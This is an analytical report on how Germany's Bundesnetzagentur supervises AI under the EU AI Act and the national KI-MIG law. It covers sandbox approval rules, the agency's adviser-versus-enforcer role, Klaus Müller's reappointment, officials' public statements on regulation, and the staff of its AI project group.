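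A company that wants to test recruitment software with real applicants can begin if the agency has not answered within 30 days of receiving its plan. The rule refers to any answer, so a request for missing documents would probably prevent automatic approval. Even with automatic approval, the company must run the test before the product goes on the market and meet the other conditions, such as the rules on informed consent. The agency also continues to supervise the test.

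The AI Act lets each country decide whether an authority's silence counts as approval of a test, and Germany has decided that it does. This protects developers from a slow authority, but when the agency is overloaded, applicants or patients may take part in a test that no official has examined. The rule's safety therefore depends on the agency having enough staff. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reports that the federal government plans no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, although its duties keep growing and the gap between its staffing and the calculated need is now huge.

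### Can the same agency advise and punish?

The Bundesnetzagentur can fine the companies it advises, so a company with doubts about its product might prefer not to ask for help. Sections 12 and 13 of the KI-MIG do not stop the agency's advisers from passing on what they learn to its inspectors.

This is a fairly small problem for the Service Desk, since reading an FAQ reveals nothing about a company's product. A bigger worry is that a company could follow the desk's guidance and still receive an order or a fine, because the guidance doesn't bind the courts or the agency.

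In the sandbox, a company reveals much more, including technical data and trade secrets, but it also gets protection from fines. Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, authorities may not fine participants for breaches of the Act if the participants keep to the sandbox plan and follow the official guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for damage to others. ZEVEDI cautions that the practical value of this protection depends on the details of the plan and on good documentation. ZEVEDI also leaves open how an authority should use what it learned from one company when it later advises a competitor, which the rule on fines does not address.

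Separating supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance also has drawbacks. North Rhine-Westphalia, which plans to become the first Land with its own AI sandbox, proposes this split in its draft. Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, supports the idea of a sandbox but expects the split to cause disputes over responsibility and more legal uncertainty than innovation. An exit report is less useful if the authority that wrote it has no say once the product is on sale.

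Botta's argument is stronger than the objection to a double role, at least for the sandbox. Companies join voluntarily and mainly want to know how their future supervisor will view their product. The agency could reduce the remaining risk by publishing a rule on when its advisers may share information with its inspectors. This would cost little and matter most to small companies, which are the least likely to have a lawyer with them when they call.

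## Who runs the agency's AI work, and what have they said about regulation?

Klaus Müller, who has led the Bundesnetzagentur since 1 March 2022, came to the job from consumer protection. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *President and Vice Presidents*, he was born in Wuppertal in 1971, studied economics in Kiel and worked at Schleswig-Holstein's development bank before he entered the Bundestag in 1998. He was Schleswig-Holstein's environment minister from 2000 to 2005. He then ran consumer organisations for 16 years, first in North Rhine-Westphalia and from 2014 at federal level. *Klaus Müller soll die Bundesnetzagentur bis 2032 führen* (Jendrischik, 2026) notes that he had been a Green politician but gave up all his political offices and seats when he moved to consumer protection in 2006.

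Müller's first years as president had little to do with AI. He took office five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and within weeks the agency became trustee of the gas importer Gazprom Germania. He became the public face of gas saving, and Germany got through the following winter without a gas shortage.

On its website, he describes the agency as a gauge for problems, which should suggest improvements when political aims turn out to be hard to meet. He also wants it not to "shy away from clear-cut decisions", and to give reasons for them that hold up in court. Both would be useful in AI supervision, where the duties are new and companies will probably challenge the first important orders.

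### A second term

Müller's first term ends in February 2027. On 23 November 2026 the agency's advisory council proposed keeping him until February 2032, according to taz's *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026), a news agency report.

The council consists of members of the Bundestag and representatives of the Länder. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Beirats bei der Bundesnetzagentur* (2025) lists six nominees from the CDU/CSU, four from the AfD and three from the SPD. The Bundesrat names the Länder's representatives. It chose an official from Baden-Württemberg's environment ministry the same day it let the KI-MIG pass (*Benennung eines Mitglieds und eines stellvertretenden Mitglieds für den Beirat*, 2026).

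The council proposes a candidate, the federal government has to agree, and the Federal President makes the appointment. The council proposed Daniela Brönstrup as vice-president on 18 March 2024, and she took office that June. The same pace would be just about fast enough for Müller. The cabinet does not appear to have decided yet, but taz called its approval a formality and expected it within weeks. The government is unlikely to reject him, because the council agreed its vote with the government beforehand.

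Müller, a Green, got the job while his party was in government. Under the current government of Christian and Social Democrats, the CDU could have tried to replace him with one of its own, but the agency's council, the Beirat bei der Bundesnetzagentur, proposed him for another term. The headline of its press release, *Beirat schlägt BNetzA-Präsident Klaus Müller für weitere Amtszeit vor* (2026), gives expertise and continuity as the reasons. The council's chairman, the CDU politician Mark Helfrich, called Müller's competence undisputed and praised his willingness to take on politically difficult issues.

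There are also more practical reasons. Ingbert Liebing, a CDU member who heads the association of municipal utilities, withdrew as a possible successor, and Müller quickly came to terms with the new government. He defended contested decisions by the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, such as subsidies for new gas power plants, and the agency softened some of its plans for network charges. The energy industry association BDEW praised his experience and openness to discussion. Liebing's association was more critical, pointing to decisions that had disappointed its members.

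Nearly all of this concerns energy, as do most of the tasks Jendrischik lists for the second term, such as new network charges and smart meters. AI probably had little to do with the decision to keep Müller, and he will have to divide his attention between it and energy.

Helfrich named the economics, transport and digital ministries, all led by the CDU, as the main supporters of Müller's reappointment. Müller also chairs the AI Market Surveillance Chamber, which has to be independent of those ministries, and a president who needs ministers' support for a second term has a reason not to annoy them. The Chamber was less than four months old when the council voted, so this conflict has been mostly theoretical, and after the appointment it should not come up again for several years.

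### Müller and Wildberger on AI regulation

When the Bundesnetzagentur opened its AI Service Desk on 3 July 2025, Müller said in the announcement that the agency wanted to "put the spotlight on the potential of artificial intelligence". He said the desk would be a reliable contact for anyone who needed help with the AI Act's new rules, and would support businesses in using AI responsibly.

In the same announcement, Wildberger, the digital minister, presented the desk as an example of how German AI supervision in general should look, "business and innovation-friendly, with slim and swift structures". Müller spoke only about the desk, which just gives advice, so his friendly tone at its launch is weak evidence of how he would enforce the law.

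Wildberger explained his own view at greater length in a speech when the KI-MIG came before the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*). He described a founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20% more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was faster and easier to implement. He called for "smart regulation" that makes innovation possible instead of choking it, and said the government was pressing for improvements to the AI Act through the digital omnibus.

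The founder's story is a weak argument about the AI Act. In March 2026 the high-risk duties did not yet apply, and software that only makes production more efficient would not normally be high-risk. Uncertainty about future rules may still have deterred German customers, but the KI-MIG can reduce only some of that uncertainty because it mainly determines who supervises what.

Wildberger promised a law without expensive extras and, as in February, without a new authority for AI. He gave the agency a role in both innovation policy and coordination, and mentioned the sandbox and the Service Desk. He came closest to discussing enforcement when he mentioned the complaints office, where citizens can report breaches, but he did not mention fines. He also said the agency would ensure uniform application of the AI Act, although its centre is purely advisory and cannot guarantee this.

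Wildberger also said in the speech that he took people's worries about AI very seriously, including worries about jobs and about children leaving their thinking to chatbots. He described safety as a "moat" for German companies, not a brake on them. He expected trustworthiness to become a decisive competitive advantage in health care, public administration and industry.

This argument supports supervision, perhaps more strongly than he intended. If customers are to choose German AI because they can trust it, someone has to find the products that don't deserve that trust, which requires inspectors as well as a help desk.

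Müller next commented on 29 July 2026, the day the agency received its powers. In the Bundesnetzagentur's announcement, he called the AI Act "a milestone for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in Europe". He said the agency would ensure security and the protection of basic rights as well as promote innovation, and that it saw itself as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". The aim, he said, was a trusted environment for developing and using AI.

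In the summer of 2025 Müller talked about potential and guidance, but in 2026 he put security and basic rights before innovation. He was also more positive about the AI Act than Wildberger, who had told parliament that parts of it urgently needed improvement. Müller praised the Act two days after the omnibus amended it.

The difference between them is still small. Wildberger presents safety mainly as an advantage for companies, while Müller presents protecting basic rights as a task in its own right. That fits their jobs, since a minister can try to change a law and a regulator has to apply it. Wildberger could have used the word "enabler" himself, and it suits the Service Desk and the sandbox, but not an authority that can enter offices and ban products.

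Neither of Müller's two statements deals with fines, staffing or the postponed high-risk duties, and neither mentions consumers. The last omission is a bit surprising, since he spent 16 years in consumer organisations and does bring that perspective to energy policy. In August 2026 he told the news site t-online that network charges had to be shared fairly. An equivalent for AI might be a promise to take complaints from rejected job applicants as seriously as questions from start-ups. But short quotes in press releases, especially launch announcements, are weak evidence of how strict he will be.

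### The two vice-presidents

Daniela Brönstrup is the vice-president responsible for digital matters, telecoms, post and rail. She has a doctorate in economics and trained as a journalist. She was director-general for digital and innovation policy at the economics ministry from 2022 to 2024, and moved to the agency three months before the ministry announced that the agency would supervise AI.

In the Beirat bei der Bundesnetzagentur's *Beirat schlägt Dr. Daniela Brönstrup als Vizepräsidentin der Bundesnetzagentur vor* (2024), the council's chairman at the time, Olaf Lies, called Brönstrup a good choice for continuing successful telecoms regulation, so AI was not the obvious reason for choosing her. Her digital duties have grown quickly since. Moraht lists the AI Act and the Data Act as new tasks in 2026 and expects a law on the transparency of political advertising to follow.

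In *15 minutes with…Daniela Brönstrup*, a December 2024 interview in the media and telecoms policy journal Intermedia, Brönstrup said she wanted to help turn the Bundesnetzagentur into a "digital agency" and announced a new department for AI and data. She said the department's work should strengthen trust in AI and make the technology understandable to everyone, "not only experts".

Brönstrup's most detailed remarks were about energy. When the interviewer asked whether anyone had thought enough about the electricity that AI data centres use, she described a trade-off between AI's benefits, including for climate policy, and its growing emissions. She said EU law already required data centres to report their energy and water use, but there were no legal requirements for the energy efficiency of AI applications. The AI Act relies mainly on technical standards and voluntary codes for energy efficiency.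 She called this "only a first step" and saw a need to monitor whether it was enough or further measures were necessary. She said the European Commission would also consider binding measures.

That is more open to additional regulation than anything Müller or Wildberger said on the occasions above. However, she was wrong to cite OpenAI for the claim that the computing power needed to train an average model grows tenfold each year. OpenAI's analysis dates from 2018 and covered the largest training runs, so it provides little evidence about average models in 2024.

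AIDAQ's *Dr Daniela Brönstrup* lists Brönstrup as a speaker on the panel "Building a German AI Security Institute" at a Berlin conference on AI and data. It does not give her position on whether Germany needs such an institute.

The other vice-president, Barbie Kornelia Haller, is responsible for energy. She has worked at the agency since 2004 and took her current post in June 2022. AI is not part of her portfolio, but as a member of the Chamber she has one of three votes on high-risk AI in policing and migration. She knows this type of panel because she chaired the agency's ruling chamber for access to gas networks for four years.

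All three members of the Chamber are economists. Under the EU directive that sets the conditions for the Chamber, members should have relevant experience and skills, particularly in data protection, but none of the official CVs lists a post in that field. Müller may come closest, since consumer organisations often deal with the misuse of personal data. The members can rely on the agency's lawyers and technicians, but they have to make the decisions themselves, so critics could reasonably ask how well their careers have prepared them.

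### The department and the AI project group

It is harder to say who is in charge below the top level. An organisation chart of 15 November 2024 puts AI in unit 903 of Department 9, which covers digital matters (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024). The unit also covered net neutrality and the internet economy. By September 2025 the agency had an AI project group, whose members presented its work to companies.

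| Name | Role or subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Sanders-Winter | Head of Department 9 | November 2024 |
| Dr Marquier | Head of unit 903, including AI | November 2024 |
| Dr Christian Bünnings | Presented AI literacy | June 2025 |
| Patrick Aurin | Co-head of the AI project group | September 2025 |
| Michael Williams | Presented the AI Act's risk levels | September 2025 |
| Lewin Grunenberg and Elena Haedecke | Presented the AI Compliance Compass | September 2025 |

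The presenters' names come from the slides for two online meetings, the Bundesnetzagentur's *8. Netzwerktreffen* (2025) and *9. Netzwerktreffen* (2025). The slides do not name the project group's other head. The chart is 20 months older than the KI-MIG, so some of the posts have probably changed, especially if the agency has created the department that Brönstrup announced. The agency's July 2026 announcement describes the Coordination and Competence Centre but does not name its head.

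The chart also shows that the agency's experience with market surveillance was in a different department from its AI unit. Department 4, which handles technical regulation, had a unit that checked radio equipment and another that recognised testing bodies. The AI unit was in Department 9, alongside units working on subjects such as the data economy and help for smaller companies. Bringing together the people who knew how to take a product off the market and those who knew about AI was presumably one of the project group's harder jobs.

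Aurin was more open about the difficulties than the agency's leaders were in their press statements. On 15 September 2025 he spoke at a webinar that the Bavarian chambers of commerce held for companies. His slides, *AI-Act Einstieg in die nationale Umsetzung für KMUs* (Aurin, 2025), list two challenges for the planned supervisory structure: resources (expertise and staff) and uniform interpretation of the AI Act. People inside the agency seem to have already known about both problems when the Bundesrat raised them six months later and the government played them down.

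According to the slides, the agency was also preparing by building market surveillance structures, expanding the Service Desk, working on technical standards and using AI internally. Aurin expected the law in the first quarter of 2026, but the agency had about four months more than planned.

Aurin's slides and those for the network meeting three days later both call harmonised standards the backbone of the AI Act in practice. These technical standards spell out how a company can meet the Act's general requirements. The agency encouraged companies to help write them, partly to keep them workable and partly to counter "overregulation". Both presentations use the same wording, so this was probably the agency's official line and not just Aurin's opinion.

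The advice is sensible because people who build AI systems know best which tests are feasible. But the companies in Aurin's audience were mostly small, and few can spare an engineer for years of committee meetings. Large companies can, and they may end up writing standards that suit their own products. The slides also invite trade unions, foundations and researchers to take part, which would help if they can afford it.
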